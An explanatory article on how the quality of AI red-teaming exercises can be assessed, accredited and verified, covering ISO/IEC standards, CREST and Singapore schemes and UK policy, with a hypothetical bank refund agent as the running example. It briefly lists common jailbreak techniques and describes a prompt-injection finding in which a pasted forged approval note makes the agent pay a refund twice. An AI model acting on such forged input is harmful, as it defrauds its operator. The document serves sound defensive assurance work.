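# Conformity assessment of AI red teaming: how the quality of a red-teaming exercise can be checked and certified

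## What red teaming and conformity assessment are

AI red teaming is a bounded exercise in which people or programs attack an AI system to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* similarly describes a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. Conformity assessment is the much older and broader practice of showing that something meets stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory testing kettles against an electrical safety standard and an auditor examining a hospital's quality system.

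Conformity assessment is being applied to red teaming because developers, their customers and regulators rely on red-team reports but can rarely tell a good exercise from a poor one. At a December 2024 workshop on AI testing held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), participants from government, universities and companies acknowledged that red teaming had no established best practices. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which came out of the workshop, adds that people often take a promise to red-team a model as an assurance that the model will be safe. CSET would like evaluators to be able to claim that testers red-teamed one system better than another. Formal schemes for checking red teaming attempt to support such claims with evidence.

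### How an exercise runs

The term "red teaming" comes from military war games, in which American planners set "blue teams" against an enemy "red team". Cybersecurity borrowed it for exercises in which skilled attackers imitate a real adversary and try to get into a particular network, and AI developers later adopted it from there. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, divides an AI exercise into planning, running, analysis and action on the results. A check of the red team's own work must cover four phases: scoping, attacking, judging and reporting. The developer makes most of the repairs afterwards.

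During scoping, the team and its client agree on what the team will attack, which access point it will use, and which harms count. In an open-ended exercise, the team looks for any unexpected behavior, while in a targeted one it might test only whether a chatbot for children can produce material about self-harm. The team also decides whom to imitate, such as an ordinary user who gets bad output by accident, a criminal who wants it, or someone who misspells words to get past a filter.

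Red teamers attack a system by sending inputs, watching what it does and adjusting their next inputs. Ofcom lists several common techniques, such as asking the model to play a character, telling it to begin its answer by agreeing, or hiding the request in irrelevant text. Models that withstand one technique often fail against several at once. Programs can do much of this work. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), an automated exercise typically has three components: an attack model that writes the inputs, the target, and a judge model that scores the target's responses.

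The judge, who may be a person or a model, decides whether each attempt succeeded. Some teams mark outputs only as safe or unsafe. The safety firm ActiveFence has used a five-point scale that separates a refusal from a failure to understand the prompt, since a model that is harmless only because it fails to understand prompts may become dangerous once it improves. The team can then calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Judges make mistakes, and Ofcom warns that inexperienced reviewers miss harmful content. It also cites OpenAI research in which automated classifiers matched lightly trained human moderators but performed worse than experienced ones.

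The report sets out the findings and usually recommends fixes. A finding is one reported failure, with evidence that it happened and the conditions under which it did. Experts told Ofcom that firms struggle to add safeguards against the flaws a red team finds, and that some skip this step in their hurry to deploy.

Red-teaming exercises vary widely in size. OpenAI invited 50 domain experts to test GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model. Meta used 350 people for Llama 2. Anthropic collected nearly 40,000 prompts from 324 crowdworkers over eight months. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts published manual exercises by scale, from fewer than 100 participants to more than 1,000, by whether the participants were expert red-teamers or specialists in another field, and by whether they worked alone or in teams. A company could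 accurately say that it red-teamed its model after almost any of these exercises.

### Benchmarks and penetration tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with known answers or agreed scoring. Every model gets the same prompts, so the scores can be compared. For example, the proof-of-concept benchmark that the industry group MLCommons released in April 2024 had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red-teamers change their attacks as they learn, which lets them follow up a weakness that nobody foresaw. Ofcom notes that this makes results hard to compare, because different models face different attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated exercises, in which models write the attacks and other models judge them, blur the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. A program that sends the same thousand stored attacks to every target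 is closer to a benchmark, even if its vendor calls it red teaming.

In a penetration test, a client authorises specialists to break into its network or software through technical flaws. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* says that AI red teaming also covers harmful behaviour and misuse. For example, a chatbot that encourages an eating disorder has failed even if nobody has broken into the system.

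*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should become a branch of cyber red teaming, because attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. The paper accepts that AI failures differ from ordinary software flaws. A typical software vulnerability comes from an isolated mistake, such as a badly set access control, and a small code change often fixes it. An AI model's failure may have no visible cause in the code, may appear only in rare situations and may have no known fix. The paper draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported the preparatory stages of a cyber engagement, such as scanning the target, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Opponents of the merger reply that AI systems are fundamentally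 different from software and that adopting the structure of cybersecurity would not suit a rapidly changing field. The dispute affects how far any conformity assessment scheme can rely on existing credentials for security testers.

Both sides could accept two limits on red teaming. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* calls it one phase in what should be a broader testing process. The earlier CSET paper notes that an exercise can prove that a weakness exists but not that the system has none. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says red-teamers usually aim for "coverage", a view of every way the system might do harm, but finds no coherent theory behind the practice. Without such a theory, it is hard to tell how much a team has covered.

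### A bank's refund agent

Suppose a bank's customer-service chat uses an AI agent that can read account records and issue refunds. The bank hires an outside firm, which sends a team of four to attack the agent for ten working days. The team reports 20 findings. One might be that a customer who pastes a forged approval note into the chat can collect the same refund twice.

Forty person-days come to about 320 hours, less than the 500 to 2,000 hours that OpenAI's 50 experts spent on GPT-4, though the bank's team has a much narrower target. That target is a whole application, made up of a model, two powers over real accounts and the software that connects them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most current red teaming concentrates on the model and neglects how it works inside such applications.

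What should the bank make of the number 20? It could mean that the agent is weak or that the team is good. It could also mean that the team wrote up five flaws in four versions each. To use the report, the bank needs to know three things:

- Competence: whether these four people had the skill to find what a capable attacker would find.
- Validity: whether each finding is real, meaning that the failure happened as described and would happen again under the stated conditions.
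- Value: whether the team's recommendations, if the bank followed them, would reduce the risk by enough to justify their cost.

A red team may be very good at finding flaws but keep poor records of them. It may also document a flaw perfectly but give useless advice on how to fix it, such as switching refunds off.

### The parts of a scheme

The rules for conformity assessment come largely from two bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), in a family of standards numbered from 17000. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a scheme as a set of rules and procedures that describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements it must fulfil, and provides the method for showing that it does. The 2013 edition covers only the certification of products, processes and services, while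 the new one covers schemes of every kind. In June 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase.

For the bank, the object might be the team's report. A requirement might be that every finding comes with a full transcript and that the team reproduced it in at least four of five attempts. The method might include having an independent checker rerun a sample of the findings. Under the draft's definition, a single technique like this is not yet a method. A scheme needs all the steps that lead to a decision. The assessor first plans the work and chooses samples ("selection"), then gathers the evidence ("determination"). Someone reviews that evidence and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, the assessor issues a statement, a step ISO calls attestation. Where the object can change, the assessor may repeat some of the work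 at intervals to keep the statement valid ("surveillance").

The hard part of assessing red teaming is setting the requirements. Under the draft, requirements should be worded unambiguously and, where applicable, specify results with limiting values and tolerances. Ofcom found no industry standards that show evaluators what "good" looks like. In April 2025, ISO/IEC registered a project for a red-teaming specification, TS 42119-7, which is meant to cover planning, execution and the documentation of findings. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, from the German member body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. The specification's stated scope is guidance, so a scheme owner would probably still have to turn its advice into requirements that an object can pass or fail. According to ISO/IEC, a companion document being drafted on the quality of systems that generate text will contain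 requirements and include red teaming among its methods.

The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 also describes a trade-off between flexibility and consistency, which matters a lot for an activity as improvised as red teaming. General rules make a scheme flexible but leave assessors to fill in the details, so two assessments under the same scheme may differ a good deal. Very detailed rules make assessments more consistent, but the scheme may become too narrow and delay innovation. For example, requiring every team to try a set list of attacks would make red-team reports easier to compare, but it would also push red teaming towards benchmarking.

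### Who assesses, and who assesses the assessors

ISO distinguishes assessors by their interest in the object being assessed. First-party assessment is done by whoever provides the object, second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. Under the draft's definitions, even an outside consultant is doing first-party work when acting on the provider's behalf and under its control. If the object is the bank's agent, the hired team may therefore count as first party, depending on how much control the bank keeps. If the object is the team's report, the team is the provider and the bank is the user, so the third party must be someone else.

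Testing, inspection and verification are ways of gathering evidence. Testing determines an object's characteristics by a set procedure, and verification confirms that a claim is true. Certification is a third party's formal statement that an object meets requirements. ISO calls such a statement a declaration when the provider issues it about its own object. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that an assessment body is competent, impartial and consistent. Some industry schemes use "accreditation" more loosely, for their approval of testing firms.

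CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards bodies (CEN/CLC TR 17894), arranges the requirements for conformity assessment in five levels. Level 1 contains the requirements for accreditation bodies, set out in ISO/IEC 17011. Level 2 covers the activities an assessment body offers, such as testing or certification, and the competence it must demonstrate for each. Level 3 contains the general standards for carrying out an assessment, and level 4 adds rules for particular subjects, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of AI management systems. Level 5 contains the requirements for the object being assessed. Above the national accreditation bodies are international agreements under which countries recognise one another's results. The European report names the forums IAF and ILAC among the administrators of these agreements.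 Global ACI (2026), a new organisation, now builds on the work of both.

For a red-teaming scheme, the upper part of this chain already exists. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS argue that, for AI systems in general, the ISO procedures are largely in place and need no addition. They find that AI still lacks specific schemes and agreed "measurands" (quantities that a test can measure objectively) with thresholds. For instance, nobody has settled at what point a model counts as robust. Red teaming has the same gap at levels 4 and 5.

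### Four possible objects

The object of a conformity assessment can be a product, a service, a person, an organisation, a claim or a combination of these. The designer of a red-teaming scheme can therefore choose what to assess, and there are four main candidates.

| Object | In the bank example | Main ISO/IEC standard for the assessor | What a positive result would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
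| The tester | Each of the four attackers | 17024 | This person has a defined competence |
| The testing firm | The attackers' employer | 17011 | This firm tests competently and impartially |
| The exercise and its report | The ten days' work and the 20 findings | 17029 | The report's claims are true |
| The AI system | The refund agent | 17065 | The agent meets stated requirements |

Accrediting testers and firms, the approach in the first two rows, aims to ensure competence. CREST, an industry body for security-testing companies, and a programme in Singapore take this approach. For individuals, a standard already exists. Global ACI (2026) describes ISO/IEC 17024, which has just been revised, as the standard for bodies that certify persons against defined competence requirements. But an accredited firm can still do poor work on a particular exercise, or send its least experienced people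 to the bank.

Supporters of verification prefer to assess the exercise and its report, because validity is a property of particular findings. The assessor treats the report as a set of claims and checks them against the evidence. ISO/IEC 17029 sets the rules for this work. An assessor can verify a claim about something that has already happened, such as "The agent paid the refund twice." Recommendations involve predictions, such as "A limit on refunds will stop this attack." ISO has a separate activity for these, called validation, which confirms only that they are plausible.

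A third camp focuses mainly on the AI system and would either certify it or place assessors inside the company that develops it. This comes closest to what the bank's customers want to know, but it also requires the strongest evidence. In the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, test results pertain only to the items tested, while a statement of conformity can cover the whole object. Red teaming is poor support for such a statement because it cannot show that no further weakness exists. The agent will also change, so a scheme would have to specify how much the bank may alter the model or its instructions before a new assessment is required. Kuch and Kirmes think that assessors can examine complex models only indirectly, through the developer's management system and continued monitoring.

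Sceptics would leave all four alone for now, on the view that nobody can yet write requirements worth certifying against.

A scheme may also combine objects. The draft's example is a maintenance process that meets its requirements only if a certified person carries it out. Similarly, a scheme for the bank could accept a red-team report only from certified testers, verify a sample of the 20 findings, and pass the result to whoever certifies the agent, if the certifier's scheme accepts outside evidence.

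## Accrediting the firms and people who test

The bank had to choose its red team before it had any findings to judge. It could compare brochures and ring past clients, but ranking the bidders takes knowledge of how to attack AI agents, and a bank with that knowledge would have little need to hire a red team. Supporters of accreditation start from this problem. In Singapore, the not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation argued that businesses struggle to identify capable AI testing firms because no clear definition of a qualified firm exists, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's policy paper *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes quality checks on such firms as a "shortcut" for customers. A specialist examines the firm once, and the bank relies on the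 specialist's judgement where its own is weak.

Assessing the firm also takes little work per exercise. If the firm runs 30 exercises a year, one annual assessment covers them all, while checking every report would require 30 checks, each by someone who had taken the time to understand a different client's system. The bank also learns whether the firm is accredited before signing a contract, whereas a check on the report comes after the bank has paid for ten days of attacks.

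Supporters can also point to secrecy. A good red-team report on the refund agent gives working instructions for stealing from the bank, so every extra assessor who reads it adds to the risk of a leak. An accreditor can study the firm's methods, staff and quality controls without seeing that report or accessing the agent. DSIT found that companies may withhold information from outside assessors for commercial reasons, or because they fear that sharing too much would put their systems at risk. CREST surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers a client is most likely to face. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 68% of respondents ranked client data and confidentiality among their top three delivery risks.

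All of this depends on inferring that a firm which tests well in general also tested this agent well.

### CREST's two AI accreditations

On 25 August 2026 CREST opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI for firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models. This is accreditation in the looser industry sense, because CREST itself approves the firms against a standard it developed with its sector.

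CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its practitioners, its methods and tools, its governance and quality controls, and its process for identifying risks specific to AI, as Tarre reported in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026). It also looks at the evidence a firm uses to support its conclusions. This comes close to checking validity, but it covers the firm's usual practice rather than individual findings. An assessor might confirm that the firm normally keeps full transcripts, but that wouldn't show that it kept one for the double refund.

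The standard covers the entire system around a model. Tarre lists applications, prompts and system instructions, retrieval mechanisms, data sources, memory, tools, plugins, the software that coordinates them, and downstream systems that the AI's outputs affect. For the refund agent, this would include the chat window, the account records, the refund tool and the system that pays the refund. As written, the standard addresses the complaint that red teams concentrate on the model and neglect the application.

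Applicants must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms outside CREST's membership may apply too, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. The prerequisite gives CREST an established baseline to build on, but it in effect treats AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming, which is disputed. This suits the refund agent, whose failures would look much like fraud. It would be less suitable for clinicians who wanted to show that they can test whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders, because they would also have to qualify as penetration testers. A buyer worried about harmful advice or bias should probably not rely much on an accreditation for security testing.

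Tarre and Compare the Cloud list the subjects of the assessment but give no pass marks, so a buyer who wants to know them needs the standard itself. CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* explains that CREST emails its standards to anyone who completes a short form. It also says that, for CREST accreditations in general, no individual has to hold a CREST qualification. CREST considers people's skills, experience and any qualifications they have, and checks whether the team as a whole has enough suitable people. The bank therefore cannot assume that each of its four attackers has passed an exam.

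The first four firms received the accreditation in November 2026. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists them as Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the UK; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore.

A firm can also hold a CREST accreditation with "AI" in its name without having attacked an AI system. On 28 July 2026, four weeks before Security Testing of AI opened, CREST began accepting applications for AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which covers firms' use of AI in their own work. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, describes its two parts. Domain 7 of the general requirements for companies covers governance, oversight and transparency in a firm's use of AI, and Annex B of the penetration-testing standard adds requirements for using AI during penetration tests. A firm that tests ordinary websites and has a language model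 draft its reports could seek this accreditation, while one that attacks chatbots entirely by hand would have little use for it.

The two accreditations are easy to confuse because the July scheme produced its first accredited firms sooner and in larger numbers. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists ten: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. None of them is among the four firms that CREST first accredited for testing AI systems. More than 50 CREST members had started the process for the July accreditation by the day it opened, so buyers will probably see it often.

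If a bank's red team uses one model to write attacks and another to judge the results, the bank has reason to care both how well the team understands AI agents and how carefully it supervises its own tools. People are still involved in this supervision at most of the firms CREST surveyed about threat-led testing. According to Pogorelec, 81% of the 26 providers used AI beyond experimentation, most commonly for reporting and assessment. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about execution let AI run tests on its own.

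### Singapore's programme

Through Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP), the AI Verify Foundation accredits firms that can assess AI systems for safety, reliability and governance risks as well as security. The foundation is a subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The programme followed the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in which 30 AI applications from 14 sectors had undergone testing since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The sandbox was meant to work out what to test and how, so the foundation had some practical experience before it began accrediting testers.

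The foundation had planned to open AI TAP by the third quarter of 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA announced it on 14 October as one of three initiatives. It is unclear which firms, if any, the foundation has accredited since then.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* divides its assessment into a technical part and a company part. Applicants must sell testing as a service, so a firm that offers only a testing product does not qualify. In the technical part, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against published guidelines, such as IMDA's Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability. Accreditation is therefore tied to a documented scope. A firm might be accredited for some kinds of test and not others, so the bank would need to check which tests the firm's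 accreditation covers.

The kit named in those criteria is for applications built on language models in general. On the day it announced AI TAP, IMDA launched a second kit, for testing AI agents. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that starts with identifying risks and designing tests. Testers using the kit look at the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes, according to Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*. This kit fits the bank's agent much better. The foundation cites the older kit only as an example, so it could use the newer one without rewriting its criteria.

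In the company part, the foundation looks at an applicant's track record, finances and operational capacity, and at whether its declared business matches what it can do. It also expects a commitment to doing business in Singapore, which has more to do with industrial policy than with the quality of red teaming. The foundation is open about wanting to build a pipeline of testing firms. It charges nothing for application or accreditation and may introduce accredited firms to potential customers. Charging no fees helps small specialist teams and keeps the foundation from depending on income from the firms it judges. But because it wants more testing firms, it has some reason to set requirements that many can meet.

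Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal. The foundation can use renewal to check that the firm has kept up and to apply any new criteria.

The AI Verify Foundation says its accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is completely safe. Testing covers a defined set of risks, which excludes emergent risks and risks that arise from integration with third-party systems or from differences between the tested and deployed systems. It also covers only the version tested, not later updates, and the client remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

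These limits would matter a great deal to the bank if its refund agent sends money through an outside payment processor, because some of the worst failures could lie in that connection. CREST's standard expressly covers tools and downstream systems, so the two schemes seem to differ most for the kind of system the bank runs. Under either scheme, the bank would need to agree the scope of the test with its red team, since an accredited firm can only attack what its client allows.

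### The UK's three options

British policy has instead started with people. DSIT looked at AI assurance as a whole, which covers measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its methods include red teaming, bias audits, risk assessments and reviews of company governance. DSIT counted more than 524 companies in the UK market in 2024 and concluded that the quality of what they sold was unclear. Some certificates of competence in AI assurance already existed, but their quality was hard to establish, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service.

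DSIT compared three ways to raise quality and left the certification of AI products outside its review.

| Option | What receives the mark | Main benefit according to DSIT | Main obstacle according to DSIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionalisation | An individual | Firms can show that they employ qualified people | Training and qualifications are still thin |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get more consistent services | Good practice is unsettled, and certification is slow and costly |
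| Accreditation | A firm | Firms gain a mark of credibility | Few standards exist to assess firms against |

DSIT judged that professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. Demand was rising, and BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, had called for a register of AI assurance professionals. DSIT also thought the market was too immature for the alternatives. It worried that certifying processes might imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods as practice improved. It cited the Common Criteria, a long-established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. A red team's methods could be out of date before such a process ended.

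DSIT thought that assurance firms offered too wide a range of services for anyone to write general accreditation requirements. Less than a year later, CREST opened an accreditation for AI testers. DSIT and CREST may both be right, because CREST covered only security testing, which it added to an accreditation that many firms already held. It did not need requirements that fit both a penetration tester and a bias auditor. DSIT was also concerned about the shortage of standards, which affects CREST's scheme too. CREST had to write its own, and an international specification for red teaming is still in preparation.

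Even for individuals, DSIT thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It distinguished professional certification, through which people develop expertise, from professional registration, where an authority assesses a person's existing skills and experience against a standard. Both require agreement on what the person should know. Research for DSIT with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms mostly train AI auditors in-house because they lack affordable, practical courses, and that there was no clear route into the work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) notes that professionalising a field can involve codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices as well as training or certification. DSIT gave the preparatory work to a consortium.

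That consortium launched in June 2026 in partnership with BCS, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the trade association techUK, BCS leads on professionalisation, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute anchor the work on innovation and measurement, and techUK leads an industry advisory group. BCS had earlier said that the consortium would spend its first year on the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework, to prepare for professional certification. On that timetable, the code and framework would be due by mid-2027 and any certificate would come later, so the British plan does not help a bank that is hiring a red team now.

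It could look for certificates that individual testers can already earn, such as the AI Testing certificate from ISTQB, a body that certifies software testers. Candidates must first pass ISTQB's Foundation Level. BCS's *ISTQB® Certified Tester Foundation Level* presents the AI certificate as suitable for testers, developers, and project managers and consultants who want a basic understanding. It covers testing AI systems, using AI to test other things, or both, two subjects that CREST took care to separate. A certificate with such a broad audience shows that its holder has studied the field, but it is weak evidence that the holder could persuade a refund agent to pay twice.

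### When an accredited firm does poor work

A properly accredited firm can still deliver a poor test. It might win the bank's contract because of its best people and then send four juniors. It might send the right people but give them too little time, or let them spend eight of the ten days on the chat window and two on the refund tool. The client may also be at fault, for instance by refusing access to the payment system. Salivio similarly notes of the CREST scheme that a tested system's security still depends on the quality of the assessment and on the repairs that follow.

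Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at the accountancy body ICAEW, welcomed DSIT's interest in the independence, competence and ethics of assurance providers but called the way they perform the work "equally important". In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Mallowah suggests that existing standards for assurance engagements, such as ISAE 3000, could apply to AI, though it is debatable whether they would be sufficient. Those standards govern how an assurer carries out a particular job, which comes after the firm has been accredited.

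Defenders of accreditation can reply that a well-run scheme keeps monitoring firms after approving them. It can take complaints from clients, read a sample of each firm's reports, and refuse to renew approval for those that fall short.

Complaints work best for failures that a client can see. If a finding has no transcript, or the bank's engineers follow the steps and no second refund appears, the bank has clear grounds to complain. Its case is much weaker when the team has missed a flaw, because the bank will usually not know unless a thief finds the flaw later. Even then, the firm can correctly say that no red team promises to find everything. A complaints procedure therefore pushes firms to write up their findings properly but does little to make them search thoroughly.

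Reading a sample of a firm's reports is a more direct check on its work. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre's approval of penetration-testing firms already covers report writing. Its *CHECK Scheme Standard* has one section on the company, one on its technical testing method and one on report writing. An accreditor of AI red teams could set similar rules and check actual reports against them.

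An accreditor that reads only a sample of a firm's reports can miss the poor ones. Suppose 3 of a firm's 30 reports last year were poor, and the accreditor reads 5 chosen at random. The chance that it misses all three is C(27,5)/C(30,5), the number of ways to pick five good reports divided by the number of ways to pick any five. This is about 57%, which leaves a 43% chance of finding at least one poor report. To raise that above 90%, the accreditor would have to read 16 reports, more than half the work of checking them all. The odds are worse if the firm picks the sample. Sampling also gives up part of the secrecy that made accreditation attractive, because someone outside the firm reads clients' findings. Removing account details and system names would help, but it would make the evidence harder to follow. And someone who has only the report can see that evidence is missing, but not which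 attacks the team never thought of.

An accreditor can penalize a firm by refusing to renew its accreditation, and an annual cycle like Singapore's is short enough for the accreditor to notice when the firm's best attackers have left. But if the firm submits the same kind of documents as in its first application, the accreditor may not find out about a year of careless exercises. A proficiency test, in which the firm attacks a system whose flaws the accreditor already knows, would add direct evidence of the firm's skill, though not of how hard it tries for a paying client.

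Accreditation can still be useful despite this objection, because a buyer choosing among unfamiliar firms only needs to improve the odds of getting a good exercise. If half of the exercises run by unaccredited firms were poor, compared with one in ten of those run by accredited firms, accreditation would be well worth having, although some clients of accredited firms would still get poor exercises. These numbers are invented, because CREST accredited its first four AI testers too recently for anyone to have real ones. The objection does mean that a firm's accreditation shouldn't be treated as evidence that the 20 findings in the bank's report are true.

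### What the buyer still has to check

The bank therefore still has checks to make before it signs. It should first establish which accreditation a bidder holds and what it covers. Accreditation for using AI responsibly in a firm's own penetration tests is useful, but it doesn't show that the firm can attack a refund agent. The bank can then ask who will do the work, what agents those people have attacked before and what they found. Naming them in the contract guards against a last-minute switch to junior staff, which neither scheme clearly prevents.

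The bank should also ask what the red team will do with its data. In CREST's survey, 92% of respondents thought that sending client information to an external or cloud-hosted AI service requires the client's explicit approval, and 62% thought the same of autonomous testing actions. Pogorelec lists the points to settle: where the provider processes and stores the data, how long it keeps them, whether anyone trains models on them, which subcontractors are involved and who has access. Providers also need to keep records of automated actions and of when people intervened. If the bank disputes a finding, the records may show whether a person or a program produced it.

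Finally, the bank can agree in advance to let the accreditor read its report, with customers' details removed. A client that agrees gives up some secrecy, and the benefit goes mostly to the testing firm's later clients. But an accreditor can sample reports only if enough clients consent.

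## Verifying each exercise and issuing a statement

After the exercise, the bank has a report with 20 findings, and people who had no part in choosing the red team have to act on it. Its directors must decide whether the refund agent can go live. The bank's payment processor may want to see the results before it connects its own systems, and an insurer may want to see them too. All of them depend on the work four people did over ten days. Even if only one in ten exercises by accredited firms is poor, readers of the report can't tell from the accreditation whether this was one of them.

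An independent verifier would check the report and put its conclusion in a written statement. This also eases the concern about secrecy, because only the verifier sees the report's working instructions for stealing from the bank, which the statement leaves out. Without a verifier, the bank must either show each outsider the full report or ask them to trust a summary it wrote itself.

Verifying individual exercises can also cover teams that an accreditation scheme would leave out. Clinicians who test whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders could have their work verified without first qualifying as penetration testers. A developer's in-house team could submit the same kinds of evidence as an outside consultancy. Any team that expects someone to try to reproduce its findings also has a reason to keep full records from the start.

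### Whose claim, and what kind

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17029, 2019) defines a claim as information declared by the client, the party that requests the verification. A report can serve as a claim if it is clear enough for a verifier to evaluate it consistently against stated requirements. For example, "On 7 October the agent paid the same refund twice" would be clear enough, but "The agent is safe" would be too vague.

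The bank cannot submit its red team's report for verification as a third party's statement, because the claim being verified must be the client's own. European Accreditation's *Question 41.8 ISO/IEC 17029 Validation and Verification* (2021) explained this for a proposed scheme for checking CVs, in which each person whose CV is verified is the client. For the refund agent, either the red team must become the client, or the bank must make its own claim that adopts the report's contents. The second arrangement probably suits outsiders better, because the bank controls access to the agent and is the party they deal with. Under ISO/IEC 17029, the client remains responsible for the claim, while the verifier is responsible for basing its statement on enough evidence.

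Another rule could cause trouble, because ISO/IEC does not treat the results of other conformity assessment activities, such as testing, inspection or certification, as something to verify under this standard. ISO/IEC is developing its red-teaming specification as part of a series called *Testing of AI*, which suggests that red teaming counts as testing in this sense. But testing as conformity assessment helps to show that an object meets stated requirements, and an open-ended red team starts without a list of them. A scheme can probably avoid the problem, because the standard allows verifiers to use test results as an input. The object of verification would then be the bank's claim about the exercise, with the team's report as part of the evidence. The bank should also keep sentences like "the agent conforms to our security policy" out of its claim, since the standard excludes statements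 of conformity too.

The team's recommendations are predictions, so they need validation instead of verification. The assessor judges whether the assumptions, limits and methods behind a prediction are reasonable, and can use simulations as evidence. The bank can also test some predictions and have the results verified. For example, it could cap refunds at one per purchase and have the red team repeat the attack. A verifier could then confirm a claim about the past, such as "the attack failed ten times on 9 November", but that result wouldn't guarantee how the agent's next version would behave.

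### From engagement to statement

*DBNS ISO/IEC 17029:2019* (2022), a copy of the standard that the Bahamas Bureau of Standards and Quality (BBSQ) issued for public comment, sets out the full procedure. Before taking a job, the verifier collects the proposed claim, the requirements that apply, the intended scope and the supporting reports and data. It checks that it understands the claim, that the requirements suit the claim and that it can get the evidence and competent staff it needs, then accepts or declines the job. If the red team kept no transcripts and the model's supplier has since retired the version the team attacked, the verifier may have almost nothing to examine and should decline.

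An outside verifier and its client next sign a contract that gives the verifier access to the relevant documents, records and people. The verifier takes responsibility for any inputs it accepts, including those that others produced. In automated red teaming, a verifier that uses the red team's own judge model to score its reruns is therefore responsible for that model's mistakes.

The verifier first estimates where the claim is most likely to be seriously wrong, taking into account the client's own controls against error, and plans to focus its evidence-gathering there. It names the team early enough for the client to object to any member. The team then collects evidence from the original data and traces it through to the claim. For the double refund, it would follow the finding from the report to the raw chat log and then to the entry in the bank's ledger. If the team has to change its plan,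 it records the reason and tells the client. Finally, it reaches a conclusion and drafts a statement.

Someone who took no part in gathering the evidence must then review the file and confirm that the evidence supports a decision. The person who decides whether to confirm the claim must meet the same condition. The standard allows one person to do both, so a job needs at least two people, one to gather the evidence and another to review it and decide. With the client's consent, a verifier can bring in an outside firm to rerun attacks, but the verifier must make the decision and issue the statement itself.

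If new facts that could materially affect the statement emerge after the verifier issues it, the verifier must tell the client and consider revising or withdrawing the statement. It may also warn others who relied on it. Proof that the team had forged a transcript would require this response, but if a thief found a 21st flaw in January, it normally wouldn't, because the statement covered 20 findings and didn't rule out other flaws.

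### Impartiality, materiality and assurance

BBSQ lists four kinds of threat to a verifier's impartiality: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, familiarity and intimidation. A verifier must not have helped to establish the claim it verifies, so a firm that designed the attacks cannot verify the results. Familiarity and self-interest are hard to avoid in AI red teaming because few people can judge an attack on an AI agent, and many of them work for red-teaming firms. They would be verifying reports by competitors or former colleagues, and a competitor might later verify one of theirs. The standard allows such relationships but requires the verifier to monitor them and to remove or minimise any threat they pose.

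The bank's own internal audit department could verify the claim as a first party, under the same impartiality requirements as an independent body. The statement must disclose which type of body issued it, and an insurer should check that first.

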